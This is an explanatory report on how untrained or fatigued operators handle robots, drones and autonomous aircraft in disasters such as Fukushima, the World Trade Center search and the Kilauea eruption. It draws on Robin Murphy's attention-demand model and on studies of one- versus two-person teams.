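# Handing Robots and AI Systems to Untrained Operators During Emergencies

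## Who ends up operating the machine, and why it happens

Fire services, utilities and armies use robots, drones and AI software in disasters, and sometimes the machine arrives before anyone at the site has learned to use it. This happened at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, which an earthquake and tsunami crippled on 11 March 2011. Less than a week later, the American company iRobot donated four tracked robots. Two were PackBots, a 40-kilogram model used for bomb disposal in Iraq and Afghanistan, and two were much heavier Warriors. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), assigned a manager, Kageharu Oikawa, to take them to the plant. "The PackBot was the first robot I encountered in my entire life," Oikawa recalled in a Nuclear Energy Institute article that eNews Park Forest republished. iRobot's engineers made a step-by-step video for the operators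 and trained them in the week after the donation, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog*. A TEPCO chronology (2016) dates the first robot entries into the reactor buildings to 17 and 18 April.

The operator is the person who directs a robot or AI system during the emergency, whatever their profession. An untrained operator has had at most a few hours of instruction on the system, but may still be the best available expert on the fire, the building or the patients. People who know the machine well but have never used it for the job at hand face a related difficulty. In both situations, someone must quickly combine knowledge of the machine with knowledge of the emergency, and usually no single person has both.

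### Three ways to staff the machine

The authority in charge (an incident commander, a plant owner or a hospital) can bring in experts on the machine, train local staff after the emergency has begun (trainers call this just-in-time training), or use a more autonomous machine that leaves the operator less to learn. It can also decide not to use a machine, sometimes with good reason. *Workshop Final Report* (Hager, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), an account of a meeting on robots in pandemics, warns that robots have made some disasters worse.

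The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue, in New York after the attack of 11 September 2001, relied on experts. Robin Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, describes how the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR) coordinated four teams of scientists who already knew the robots, one of which Murphy led. CRASAR responded within six hours, but a Navy team from San Diego had to wait for flights to resume and arrived on 14 September. The scientists were also civilians on hot, unstable rubble, and the federal rescue task forces that took them along were responsible for their safety. The task forces kept robot operators with no field experience off the rubble, because supervising a civilian takes a rescuer away from the search. For voids too dangerous for civilians, CRASAR gave the task forces' own search specialists what Murphy calls "hasty training", and the task forces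 tended to pick robots that were easier to operate.

Experts can also lack local knowledge about what responders need to receive. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene struck Florida in 2024, a machine-learning model from Texas A&M University graded building damage from drone photographs. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) reports that the model covered 415 buildings in 18 minutes of computing. This was the first known operational use of such a model on drone images. But the output formats did not at first suit the decision-makers, and the researchers had to produce versions for common mapping software. The researchers also did not choose what to photograph. According to *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System* (2025), the agencies flew the drones for their own purposes, and the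 researchers worked with whatever usable imagery resulted.

Training local staff means the operators already know the site. One of the lead operators at Fukushima, a contractor's employee who blogged under the initials S.H., wrote that TEPCO people from headquarters were not very familiar with the buildings. The operators knew the layout down to individual cables and pipes. But training takes time, and Hager and colleagues think TEPCO spent too long on it. The company insisted on training its own personnel, which took a month, and Hager and colleagues write that in hindsight everyone generally considers this a mistake.

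I'd be an odd sort of mistake, though, if the robots would have waited anyway.

[Correction: the line above should read "It would be an odd sort of mistake, though, if the robots would have had to wait anyway."]

Scientific American's *Robot measures radiation at Fukishima Daiichi site, verdict unclear* attributed the delay to radiation and heat, which threatened to stop the robots from working. A crew flown in from iRobot would have faced the same conditions. The stronger objection to training on the spot is that local staff are already overloaded. Hager and colleagues doubt that nurses would sit through several days of robot training even in quiet times, and in a pandemic nurses lack both the time and the rest.

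Operators need less training when the machine does more of the work. Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025) describes an August 2025 exercise in Michigan in which a National Guard sergeant, who was not an aviator and had trained for less than an hour, planned and commanded helicopter flights from a tablet. While on a boat on Lake Huron, the sergeant directed a resupply mission 70 nautical miles away. AIN (2025) reports similar tests for wildfires, in which a ground operator used a tablet to send a Black Hawk to fill its water bucket and look for a burning brush pile.

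This arrangement can put someone who knows the site in command without weeks of lessons. The time goes into engineering the machine before the disaster, so an authority can choose this arrangement only if somebody has already built one. The risk is that the operator will need something the short lesson left out. Both accounts also describe easier conditions than a disaster would present. The first is the maker's own account of a planned exercise. In the second, a fire district had prepared the fires and safety pilots were aboard the helicopter.

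### Normal, novel and emergency use

"Trained" and "untrained" are rough labels, because someone who knows a machine thoroughly may still have to use it in unfamiliar conditions. Murphy's *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* makes a finer distinction between normal, novel and emergency use. Normal use is routine. In novel use, something about the routine has changed. In emergency use, the responsible authority has declared an abnormal situation time-critical. This definition covers a hurricane but not a hospital emergency room.

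Novelty can enter in five places:

- the robot, through a new model, an added sensor or a software update;
- the mission, when the goal, the tasks or the accepted procedure changes;
- the robot's surroundings, such as the cramped and cluttered inside of a collapsed building;
- the people, when newcomers join, roles shift, or a skilled operator is ill or out of practice;
- the people's surroundings, which may be freezing, deafening or breathable only through a mask.

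An emergency usually gives a robot a new kind of mission, but not always. At Fukushima, a drone that normally tracked vehicles in the desert inspected the reactor buildings, while ground robots built for bomb squads and soldiers did their ordinary work of opening doors, going inside and looking around. Emergencies also wear operators down, whether or not the mission is new.

Murphy's account of the 2018 Kilauea eruption in Hawaii shows how much can change even for a skilled crew. CRASAR sent five drone pilots, three of them veterans of several disasters. On the night of 14 May they were given a routine survey, so the mission was the only one of the five things on the list that had not changed. The drone carried a new thermal camera, and the pilot had not flown that drone model for over a month. He or she had to take off in the dark from a small clearing among power lines, while contending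 with gas masks and nearby explosions.

The list gives every change equal weight, so a new camera counts as much as a wholly new crew, though the crew would presumably matter far more. The list therefore works better as a set of questions to ask before launch than as a measure of danger.

### Words for dividing the control

In teleoperation, the operator commands every movement, usually through a camera image. All the robots at the World Trade Center worked this way. In a highly autonomous system, the operator names a destination and the machine finds its own way there. Variable autonomy lets control pass back and forth between operator and machine during the task.

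Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, ran an experiment with a simulated search-and-rescue robot. The operator could steer with a joystick or click on a map and let the robot drive to that point. Under human-initiative control, only the operator could switch between the two, by pressing a button. Under mixed-initiative control, the software could also switch. The software compared the robot's progress with that expected of an expert and used the gap to infer whether a switch was needed.

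In the experiments in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019), the researchers sometimes added noise to the robot's laser range finder, which spoils its self-driving, and sometimes gave the operator a visual puzzle to solve. With human-initiative control, an operator absorbed in the puzzle has to remember to hand over the driving, and one whose robot is navigating badly has to notice and take it back. Mixed-initiative software can make either switch without being asked, so the operator has to understand that control may change hands without a button press. The paper identifies conflict over control as a major challenge for such systems.

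A mode is a setting that changes what the same input makes the machine do. The PackBots at Fukushima had a video-game controller that worked either the tracks or the arm, and S.H. complained about having to switch between them every time. On stairs, the operator had to move the arm at the start and end of a climb to shift the robot's centre of gravity and keep it from flipping over, so they had to switch modes when the robot was least stable. Variable autonomy adds more modes, since a joystick that steers the robot under teleoperation may do something else, or nothing, while the software is driving.

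### Who was at the controls

The famous cases differ more than people often assume. At the World Trade Center, roboticists did most of the robot driving. At Fukushima, plant workers learned to drive the robots. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, professional pilots flew the underwater vehicles but had to work on unfamiliar equipment at the wellhead.

| Event | Machine | Operator | What was unfamiliar |
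|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center, 2001 | Small tracked robots | Mostly roboticists, some with rescue or bomb-disposal experience | The rubble |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Underwater vehicles | Professional pilots | The equipment on the well |
| Fukushima, 2011 | PackBot | Plant workers | The robot |
| Kilauea, 2018 | Small drones | Experienced drone pilots | A new camera and the flying conditions |
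| Michigan exercise, 2025 | Autonomous helicopter | Soldier with under an hour's training | The aircraft |

Only the last row clearly fits the definition of an untrained operator, and it describes an exercise. Fukushima is harder to classify. Chiou and colleagues report "minimal training" there, while Hager and colleagues report a month of training. The operators were certainly novices when the robots arrived, but they had probably had much more than a few hours with a PackBot by the time one entered a reactor building.

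Hager and colleagues call Fukushima the notable exception to a general pattern in which robot experts, not end users, operated the robots. Murphy helped organise their workshop and has worked on many of the deployments, so much of this record comes from people who supplied the experts. They were well placed to know who operated the robots, but their view that experts should do so deserves a little more caution. There are few examples of true novices operating robots in real disasters, so evidence about what novices can do has to come largely from experiments and exercises.

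### Why the problem persists

Developing emergency robots in advance does not guarantee that they will work, or that trained operators will be available, when a disaster comes. Japanese organisations developed a series of such robots after a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in 1999, but *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* (Kawatsuma, Fukushima and Okada, 2012) reports that they could not work when the 2011 disaster came. One set was still in its containers. Money for maintenance had run out, no trained operators remained, and some parts were no longer sold. Engineers later concluded that the robots would not have suited the conditions at Fukushima anyway, so a trained crew alone would not have been enough.

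Robots generally end up with untrained operators because disasters are rare, and particular kinds, such as mine collapses, are rarer still, Murphy says in Donaldson's *Rescue bots*, an interview in Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025). A robot bought today may sit for years until nobody knows how to use it, while the technology changes about as fast as smartphones do. Murphy says responders will not invite a team to the next disaster unless its robot is running within about 20 minutes.

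Everyday use is the more promising remedy. Hager and colleagues count 203 instances of robot use in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, only 13 of them for new missions. Many of the robots were already in use in hospitals and public safety. But familiarity with a machine helps less when the machine keeps changing. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, a drone manufacturer issued a mandatory software update that introduced a dangerous bug, and Murphy expects continuous product development to make off-normal use more common. A standing programme also takes a long time to build. Firehouse's *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026) describes a 14-year process at New York's fire department, the largest in the United States.

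## How an emergency uses up an operator's attention

People who know a robot well still make mistakes with it in a disaster. By Murphy's count, human error caused more than half of the failures in disaster deployments. Her explanation starts with a person's limited attention. Directing a robot uses some of it, and an operator in an emergency has less to begin with.

### Murphy's model

The model divides the work of directing a robot into three kinds of demand. Task demands come from doing the job with the particular machine. They rise when an update changes a familiar procedure, when the mission requires a new skill, or when a pilot who usually flies by day has to fly at night.

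Perceptual demands come from trying to understand a distant place through a camera and a screen. The view may be from just above the floor or from high overhead, the place may be in ruins, and the display may leave out something the operator needs. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Murphy sent drone pictures of damaged buildings to structural engineers, who found the pictures harder to use than they had expected. She explains in the National Science Foundation's *Robots to the rescue* that the drone photographs lacked the way "things pop up at you" on the ground.

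Teamwork demands come from dealing with the robot and everyone else involved. A drone pilot may have to talk to a safety observer and an engineer who has never worked with the crew, while officials watch.

Murphy draws all this as two circles, one for the attention a person has and one for the attention the work consumes. She gives no formula, but the idea is easy to write as an inequality. If T, P and W are the task, perceptual and teamwork demands and C is the person's capacity, the operator is fairly safe while

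T + P + W < C

Errors become more likely as the demands on an operator's attention approach the limit, even before they reach it. An operator with plenty of attention to spare can still make mistakes for other reasons.

In an emergency the right side shrinks. Call the loss L, and the condition becomes

T + P + W < C − L

Emergencies reduce operators' attention both physically and psychologically. Responders may sleep only in three-hour naps, work a day shift and then a night shift, and rest in conditions close to camping. They can also hardly avoid thinking about the disaster or worrying about the robot. In her talk *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*, Murphy says that protective gear and rusty skills also reduce capacity.

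She uses L to distinguish a novel event from an emergency. A rested crew trying out a new camera on an ordinary day faces higher demands, but it can set its own pace and take breaks, so L stays small. In her model, L is always above zero in an emergency, even if the robot and the mission are completely familiar. She assumed this and did not measure it. L may be very small for a fresh crew on the first morning of a flood.

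The single sum is also a simplification. Murphy bases the model on the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, in which people have several partly separate stocks of attention. The inequality does not account for the fact that watching two screens is harder than watching one and listening to a colleague, even if the amount of information is the same.

### The same search, safe and unsafe

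Suppose an operator drives a small tracked robot through a collapsed building, and a rested person has 100 units of attention (all numbers here are invented). Driving takes 30 units, making sense of the picture takes 25, and talking to the team takes 10. At a disaster, lack of sleep reduces the operator's attention by 20 units, worry by 10, and wearing a respirator by another 10.

| Situation | Demands | Capacity | Margin |
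|---|---|---|---|
| Trained operator, exercise | 65 | 100 | 35 |
| Trained operator, disaster | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| Untrained operator, exercise | 85 | 100 | 15 |
| Untrained operator, disaster | 85 | 60 | −25 |

For the trained operator, the search is the same in the first and second rows. A crew's success in an exercise could therefore be a poor guide to whether it can do the job on the third night of a disaster. The untrained operator needs 20 more units for driving, because they have to think about actions that the expert does by habit. They still cope in the exercise, but with little to spare.

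With these numbers, a rested novice would also be safer than an exhausted expert. This result depends entirely on the figures chosen, but the model allows it, and it is relevant to an authority deciding whether to keep its only expert at the controls for a second day.

Murphy says in her talk that unstructured environments "effectively double" an operator's cognitive workload. Taken literally, this would raise the trained operator's workload from 65 units to 130, too much even for someone fully rested. She gives no measurement for the claim, so it is safer to read it as meaning that the work is much harder.

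### Searching the World Trade Center

The search of the World Trade Center from 11 to 21 September 2001 is the best-documented case for checking the model. Murphy's team from the University of South Florida recorded the robots' camera footage, although someone later taped over two runs from 12 September. *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response* (Casper and Murphy, 2003) presents 17 findings from the data, and a colleague counted the operators' errors in a thesis. The figures below come from Murphy's *Trial by Fire*.

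The operators spent very little time running the robots. Responders called the robots out eight times and used them four times, searching eight voids in all. An average run lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds, and the longest lasted 24 minutes 40 seconds. They ran the robots so little mainly because the rubble was rarely safe to search, and rescue teams themselves sometimes spent a whole 12-hour shift without getting onto it. Most task forces also knew nothing about the robots, and many expected the much larger machines that bomb squads use.

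On the night of 18 September, one crew spent most of a 12-hour shift waiting and searched for 13 minutes. It made two attempts of about six and a half minutes each, and a robot broke down in both. Two members then went back to the convention centre four miles away, where the teams were staying, to fetch a spare robot for parts.

Operators could not rest while they waited, because they had to be ready to start at once. A camera on a pole gives a rescuer a picture at the flip of a switch, and on several occasions rescuers walked away from a slower robot. The crews learned to keep the robots powered up, so that a rescuer who asked to look into a void got the first image from inside in less than two minutes. To reach the void, an operator might first have had to crawl over rubble, walk along beams or climb down a ladder. SpaceNews' *Robot “babies” go where rescue workers and dogs cannot* adds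 that the Florida team had respirators rated for asbestos.

Once a robot was inside, operators struggled mostly to perceive its surroundings. The most commonly used robots were the size of a shoebox and sank into the paper that filled many voids. Something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run. The picture gave no sense of depth and no view to the sides, so a robot would roll over an object or jam against an obstacle that the operator could not see.

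Experienced operators spent about 10% of the running time adjusting the headlights. This achieved nothing because the camera compensated for brightness automatically, as the operators knew. They said they were trying to do "something, anything" to get a better view. For another 8.9% of an average run, the robot was stuck on top of rubble or, in the case of one model that could change shape, in the wrong configuration. Collisions happened about once every four runs. For a run of average length, this works out to roughly 73 seconds with a blocked camera, 40 seconds on the headlights and 36 seconds stuck or wrongly configured, though some of that time may overlap.

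The headlight figure is the most useful of these for anyone planning to train novices. The operators had the knowledge they needed, so a lesson on the camera would not have helped. A better view might have helped, or a display showing that the adjustment had no effect. Murphy likewise attributes the collisions and the stuck robots to missing sensors and poor interfaces. In terms of the inequality, those errors came mainly from a large P, so they are weak evidence about L. A manufacturer can reduce P years before a disaster.

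Murphy's evidence for fatigue is a single image from inside a hollow steel beam in the wreckage of Tower 2. It shows three sets of human remains: a torso, a head and a hand. Many task-force members watched the footage repeatedly at the site but identified only the torso. Firefighters from Hillsborough County, Florida, noticed the head and hand when they reviewed the tapes in Tampa. Murphy concludes that unaided human perception may not be good enough for search, especially when people are physically and mentally exhausted.

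Fatigue is a plausible reason, but the reviewers in Tampa were also away from the noise and danger, and presumably had more time. Their department had taken part in studies with Murphy's group since 1999, so some of them may have been more used to a robot's low, narrow view. The example shows that several people can look at the same picture and miss something important. Nobody knows how often this happened at the site, because there is no list of what the robots passed.

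The operators behind these figures also mostly knew their machines. The task forces' search specialists received "hasty training" in the evacuated buildings where crews ate and napped between call-outs, but Murphy does not report how any of them performed with a robot. The World Trade Center response therefore offers almost no evidence about how novices operate robots.

The task forces' choice of robots offers some evidence about what people choose when they expect to be short of attention. They preferred easier robots, which fits Murphy's model because an easier robot lowers T for everyone who might have to drive it. They also turned down the PackBot, which could move better in larger voids, because it was visibly still a prototype. Most of the voids were too small for it anyway, so they probably lost little by turning it down, though they could have lost more in a building with wider spaces.

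### Tired crews at Kilauea and after Hurricane Michael

At the World Trade Center, operators faced strange surroundings and exhaustion at the same time. Murphy uses the 2018 eruption of Kilauea to separate the effects of the two, because the drone crew there did similar work for several days while growing more tired.

The five pilots had arrived in Hawaii with jet lag. They worked more than 12 hours on 14 May and more than 24 on 17 and 18 May, often in respirators because of the sulphur dioxide, and stayed about an hour and a half's drive from the flying sites. They made 28 flights by day and 16 by night. On the first night, electromagnetic interference disturbed the drone's compass. The drone changed direction at random, and the pilot, who was already out of practice, had to work harder to navigate. The crew still completed the mission.

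By 16 May flying the drone had become routine, and the crew was mapping a site it had mapped before. It had to fly the mission three times because the drone did not record the images correctly on the first two flights. Murphy presumes that the pilot or the data manager had made a mistake setting up the software or transferring the data. The crew went through the steps in increasing detail until the sequence worked. The next day, a pilot took some time to find that an altitude limit left over from an earlier flight was stopping the drone from climbing. Murphy writes that the only thing that had changed in both incidents was the crew's lack of sleep and rest.

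The mapping failure fits the model well if human error caused it. Murphy acknowledges that the software could have been at fault, but cites as evidence against this that the problem never came back. This evidence is not decisive, because intermittent software faults can also disappear.

Hurricane Michael reached Florida on 10 October 2018. Over the next four days, 11 pilots in six squads made 80 flights. This deployment had a steadier pace. Apart from one night mission, the squads worked from early morning to sundown, and those with several pilots took turns flying. But eight people slept on cots in an emergency operations centre two hours from the damage, and five of the pilots had never flown with CRASAR's regular pilots.

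Several squads mislabelled their data, and the data manager corrected the labels. Murphy suspects the cause was unfamiliarity with the protocols, made worse by fatigue, the rush to finish before dark and the excitement of being at a disaster.

The other error could have destroyed two drones. One squad told its drone to map an area that overlapped the area assigned to a neighbouring squad. The starting points the two squads had chosen happened to bring both drones into the overlap at the same time and height. The more experienced squad saw the other drone, changed altitude and abandoned its mission. It is unclear whether the other squad ever noticed.

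From the two deployments, Murphy concludes that the physical and psychological effects of an emergency may be the primary source of human error. The near-collision after Michael does not support this very well, because it happened on the deployment with the more orderly schedule, and she traces it to an inexperienced squad and the unusual presence of a second drone nearby. Both causes belong on the demand side of the inequality. Her abstract calls the errors after Michael "minor" and those at Kilauea "more notable", which seems to understate the seriousness of the near-collision and overstate that of having to fly a map three times.

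### The missing comparison

None of these records includes a rested crew doing the same job, so it is impossible to say how many of the errors would have happened anyway. Drone pilots also mislabel files on quiet days, and well-rested people also miss things in poor video. Counting errors per flight does not help much, because two incidents in 44 flights at Kilauea and two kinds of error in 80 flights after Michael are too few to compare, and the errors varied too much in seriousness for a total to mean much.

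The people who kept the records were also taking part, which gave them access that no outside researcher had. They were frank about their own mistakes, but they could only write down errors that somebody noticed, and a tired crew presumably notices fewer.

A more basic problem is that the model can explain almost any error after the event, by attributing it to a large L if the crew was tired or to some high demand if the crew was rested. To test the model, researchers would have to measure sleep and workload before knowing how a mission turned out, or have the same people do the same search both rested and tired. Murphy writes that she and two colleagues at Texas A&M University, Ranjana Mehta and Camille Peres, are working to quantify the difference between normal and off-normal events. Until someone does, the model is useful for finding where the load on an operator comes from, but planners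 should not use it to predict how many errors a crew will make.

### Two people with one robot

Adding a second operator is the most studied remedy. The two can divide the driving and the looking between them, but they then have to talk to each other. In the invented example, a partner might cut the exhausted operator's perceptual demand from 25 units to 10 and raise the teamwork demand from 10 to 15. The total would fall from 65 to 55, just under the 60 available.

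The small robots in New York needed two people because their power and control signals came through a cable that a second person had to handle. On average, that person pulled the cable 7.75 times per run to keep it from tangling and 9.25 times to help the robot climb or get deeper into the rubble, for a total of more than two pulls a minute.

The best-known result is that two operators working together are "nine times more likely to find a victim" than one. *Up from the Rubble*, which draws on CRASAR's data from three disasters and nine field exercises, reports this figure, and Murphy elsewhere describes it as a finding from experiments. Because the difference is so large, it matters a great deal what the researchers compared.

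The most likely source of the factor of nine is a 2002 field exercise in Connecticut with 28 robot operators. *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction* (Burke, Murphy and colleagues, 2004) summarises it. Observers filmed the operator and the robot's view, and trained raters coded who spoke to whom and about what. The raters scored operators who talked more with their teammates about the goals of the task as having a better grasp of the situation, and these operators found the victim more often. This is a correlation, and all the operators already had someone to talk to. Good operators may have had more to say, or an easy run may have left them more time to talk. If the factor of nine comes from this exercise, it describes how well people worked together, so an incident commander cannot use it to estimate what a second person would add.

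In *The Impact of Single-Operator Versus Team Tele-Operation of a Search Vehicle*, Matheson, Donmez and colleagues (2013) ran a controlled comparison of people working alone and in pairs. They gave 24 University of Toronto students, none of whom had used the system, 15 minutes of training and a practice mission. Eight students worked alone and the others formed eight pairs, in which one person drove while the other worked the sensors and gave directions. Each person or pair drove a simulated vehicle through a tunnel network with one source of poisonous gas and a school with three sources of radiation.

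The pairs finished both missions faster than people working alone, and the differences were statistically significant (p = 0.02 in the tunnels and 0.004 in the school). They also rated the system as easier to use. In the school, which had far more obstacles, people working alone switched their gaze between the two screens about twice as often as the two members of a pair combined. But collisions, errors and perceived workload did not differ significantly.

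These participants were completely untrained operators, so the experiment bears directly on the problem. It provides evidence that a second person saves time, but not that a second person prevents mistakes. With only eight cases on each side, it could easily have missed a moderate reduction in mistakes. Matheson and colleagues suggest that people may have held their accuracy steady and let only their speed vary. The students were rested, and exhausted people in an emergency might not be able to stay as accurate.

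It may also help if the partner can see what the robot's camera shows. In *RSVP*, Burke (2006) studied 25 two-person teams of rescue personnel at exercises in California and New Jersey. Each team searched a rubble pile for mannequins under four conditions, with the partners together or apart and with or without a shared view from the robot's camera. The results suggest that sharing the view helped teams find more mannequins, but the effect was only borderline significant (p = 0.05) and the results differed between the two sites. Whether the partners were together or apart made no significant difference to the number found. In an earlier disaster drill with five operators, Burke had observed that operators who were struggling to understand the scene turned to their teammates, and together they related what the robot showed to what they already knew.

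Drone teams working near damaged buildings may need a third person. When Murphy's team analysed the workload after Katrina, it concluded that one person could not safely fly and take photographs at the same time. It settled on one person to fly, one to look and one to watch for safety. This made operations more expensive and, she told NSF, did not make her popular. The photographs also need attention once the flight is over. After floods in Texas in 2015, a single 20-minute flight produced about 800 photographs. Each took at least a minute to inspect, so inspecting them all would take more than 13 hours.

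### Leaving some attention to spare

Murphy's other recommendations each address one side of the inequality. She advises against introducing new equipment or software during a response, to limit the demands on operators, and suggests a warm-up area where they can refresh old skills or try a new sensor before the mission. Squads should contain as few newcomers as possible. Checklists, rehearsals and the airline rule against unnecessary talk in the cockpit also help, and people who are not needed should stay away from the pilot.

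She recommends rest requirements to protect operators' capacity, but expects crews to break them when lives depend on it. Breaking them is sometimes reasonable. Evacuating people safely matters more than losing a drone over a lava field, so a commander may accept a tired pilot there but refuse one near a helicopter.

Murphy advises against keeping automation in reserve to take over when the operator is worn out. A tired operator may not trust it, and supervising an unfamiliar function takes attention that the operator no longer has. She also asks why anyone would use automation only in extraordinary situations if it is good enough to replace a person.

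## What people can learn in hours

Training reduces the attention an operator spends on the controls, but how much a few hours of it can achieve depends heavily on the job. In a simulator, people came close to an expert's speed after less than half an hour of instruction. At Fukushima, a capable plant worker practised on and off for two weeks before he described driving a robot through a damaged reactor building.

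### Learning to drive the PackBot

iRobot's engineers gave the first Japanese operators their lessons in late March 2011, and the PackBots entered a reactor building on 17 April. Training went on after that, because more people had to learn. S.H. joined the robot team in late April, and the blog posts that IEEE Spectrum translated follow a second group of operators who learned the machine while missions were already under way.

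S.H. first drove a PackBot on 26 April. The next day he practised outdoors in a low-radiation area, but in full protective clothing, which he said dulled his thinking. He used the robot to open a heavy steel door with a round knob, which the others told him nobody had managed before. He found rubble harder, because the real pieces were less regular than the blocks in a university laboratory and the camera showed very little of them.

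By 9 May the team was practising on stairs with a 300-metre optical-fibre cable, because radio was unreliable inside the buildings. The robot had to climb backwards, turn around on a small landing and avoid driving over its own cable. S.H. thought the team handled the cable well but was still weak at balancing the robot with its arm, especially on the landings. On 10 May he piloted a PackBot in reactor building 3, where he pushed rubble out of the way and got the robot through double doors. The team held its final stair rehearsal the next day in reactor building 5, which was less damaged.

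Two weeks therefore passed between S.H.'s first try at the controls and the first reactor mission he describes as pilot. This figure comes from one man's account of himself. He said a backhoe was easier to work than the robot, so he had probably operated heavy machinery before. He practised between other duties, often while the robots' batteries were charging, so he must have spent far fewer hours at the controls than two weeks suggests.

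Practice continued into June. The team steered two robots through a door into the company's locker room, where the earthquake had spilled clothing over the floor. Clothes got caught in the treads, and the trainees learned to pull them out with the robot's arm. On 3 June, in reactor building 1, two robots could not get back up a dusty slope to the exit. The operators freed them by giving them running starts and clearing scraps from underneath them.

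People disagreed about how hard the controls were. *Deployment of Robotics to stabilize the accident at Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (Arahata, 2016), a presentation by a TEPCO engineer, lists the robots as easy to operate with a game controller. But S.H. had to switch that controller between driving and arm movement halfway up a staircase, and IEEE Spectrum reports that operators wore up to five pairs of gloves and looked at the screen through a bulky mask. A controller can be easy to learn at a desk and still be awkward in those conditions, so an instructor who teaches people with bare hands will overestimate what they can do in an emergency.

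Sometimes it is better to remove a task than to teach it. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) wanted to send in a robot with a camera that locates sources of gamma radiation, and workers had to carry the equipment through the turbine building. Kawatsuma, Mimura and Asama (2017), in *Unitization for portability of emergency response surveillance robot system*, explain that carrying it in pieces would have meant reattaching the camera on site and aligning it precisely while wearing one cotton glove and three rubber ones. The team left the camera on the robot, added grips and shoulder belts, and had two people carry the whole 70-kilogram unit, so nobody had to learn the alignment.

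S.H.'s experience with the Warrior shows how little a skill may carry over to another machine. The Warrior came from the same maker as the PackBot and used the same computer and game controller, and after the first day S.H. wrote that he had not mixed up the buttons. The team then tried it on the stairs of the company's office, which they had chosen because the building was already wrecked. A PackBot could stop halfway up a flight, but the Warrior weighed about 250 kilograms and its two treads gripped unequally, so stopping there could send it sliding out of control. S.H. put two holes in the plaster, and the team learned that the Warrior would not manage the stairs inside the plant.

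### Quince and the limits of rehearsal

The Japanese robot Quince, which ran on tracks and had four movable flippers for climbing, reached the plant later. Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues describe the preparations in *Emergency response to the nuclear accident*. Engineers tested the robot's electronics under gamma radiation and fitted a communication cable after finding, at a similar plant, that radio would not work reliably inside a reactor building. They also added equipment for installing a water gauge in a flooded basement. Meanwhile, TEPCO's prospective operators trained in a laboratory. Arahata says the modifications took two months, so the operators had time for far more than a hurried lesson.

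The team delivered Quince on 20 June. S.H. wrote on 23 June that rehearsals were under way in reactor building 5. TEPCO employees were due to operate the robot, and contractors were there to carry it, set it up and help. He was to navigate, because he knew the site much better than they did. On 24 June Quince went into reactor building 2 to install the gauge, but it got stuck on a staircase landing and never reached the basement. The landing was too narrow for it, according to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Robots to the Rescue*.

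This failure seems to have come more from missing information than from a lack of skill. Even a good driver cannot turn a robot in a space too small for it. Either the rehearsal had left out that kind of turn or the two buildings differed at that point. In both cases, knowing the width of the landing would have helped the crew more than another week at the controls, but the radiation made it hard for anyone to go and measure it.

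Quince did much better afterwards. It reached the third floor of the same building on 8 July, which Arahata lists as the first time a robot got upstairs. Asama (2021), in *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning*, adds that Quince helped a PackBot check a cooling system on 22 July and surveyed the fifth floor on 20 October. Its communication cable failed on the way back, and Quince stopped permanently on the third floor.

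TEPCO and the robot's makers responded mainly by changing the machine. The next version, which went into service in February 2012, had automatic cable winding, a backup radio link and simpler operation. Training also changed, but more slowly. JAEA's *Development of a Test Method for Remotely Operated Robots for Decommissioning* (2017) cites trouble with robot operations at the plant as a reason to train operators for their particular mission in purpose-built test fields.

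### "Minimal training" or a month?

Chiou and colleagues write that the Fukushima operators had minimal training, while Hager and colleagues write that training took a month. They are mostly describing different things. iRobot donated the robots by about 17 March and they entered a reactor building on 17 April, so a month is roughly the whole interval, including delivery, lessons, practice and waiting. "Minimal training" is accurate if it refers to formal instruction, which IEEE Spectrum places within a single week. It is a poor description of everything the operators did, because the IEEE Spectrum article that Chiou and colleagues cite for the claim describes extensive exercises.

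None of these accounts records how many hours anyone spent at the controls before 17 April. Training may not have caused the whole delay. Asama describes a chaotic early response in which TEPCO could not keep track of which robots were available or what they could do, and robot builders did not know what the plant needed. This confusion probably took up some of the month.

### Was TEPCO wrong to train its own people?

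Hager and colleagues report a general view that outside experts could have driven the robots from the first day, and that early information about the reactors was worth more than the same information in mid-April.

The argument for local operators is that they already knew the site. S.H. wrote that he and the other operators, eight to ten people from two contractors and the radiation staff, had the buildings "totally in our heads". They could picture the place from a flat plan, while newcomers lost their bearings. S.H. learned to use the robot in two weeks, but an outsider could not have learned the buildings that well in a week. If only one person will operate the robot, it may be quicker to train a plant worker than to familiarize a roboticist with the plant.

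The operators also made suggestions that an outsider might not have made. When the team turned a Warrior into a vacuum cleaner for radioactive dust, S.H. proposed mounting the nozzle on the robot's arm. He reported that radiation on the cleaned floor fell by about 10% on average, though Asama judged that the cleaning had little effect.

Arahata makes a more general argument for involving the user, in the form of an equation:

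chance of success = value of the technology × quality of the user's feedback

The second term includes information about conditions on the site. Nobody could put numbers into this formula, but because the terms are multiplied, a better robot will not make up for operators who know nothing about the building.

However, this argument supports training the people who knew the buildings, and TEPCO did not always do that. It chose employees from its headquarters to drive Quince, so the drivers were new to the robot and did not know the building well. *American Robots in Japan Highlight Nuclear Safety Myth* (Tobe, 2011) reports that the American robot suppliers iRobot and QinetiQ complained that TEPCO picked senior employees for the lessons, although people in their twenties who played video games were better suited. This is a brief report of two suppliers' opinions, but S.H. also noticed in his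 first post that a young colleague was good at driving.

An expert can drive while a plant worker sits alongside and navigates, so there is no need to choose between them. S.H. navigated in this way several times. The pair would have to talk constantly, which takes attention, and iRobot's staff would have needed interpreters and protection from radiation. The arrangement would still have been sensible for the first few weeks, while local drivers practised.

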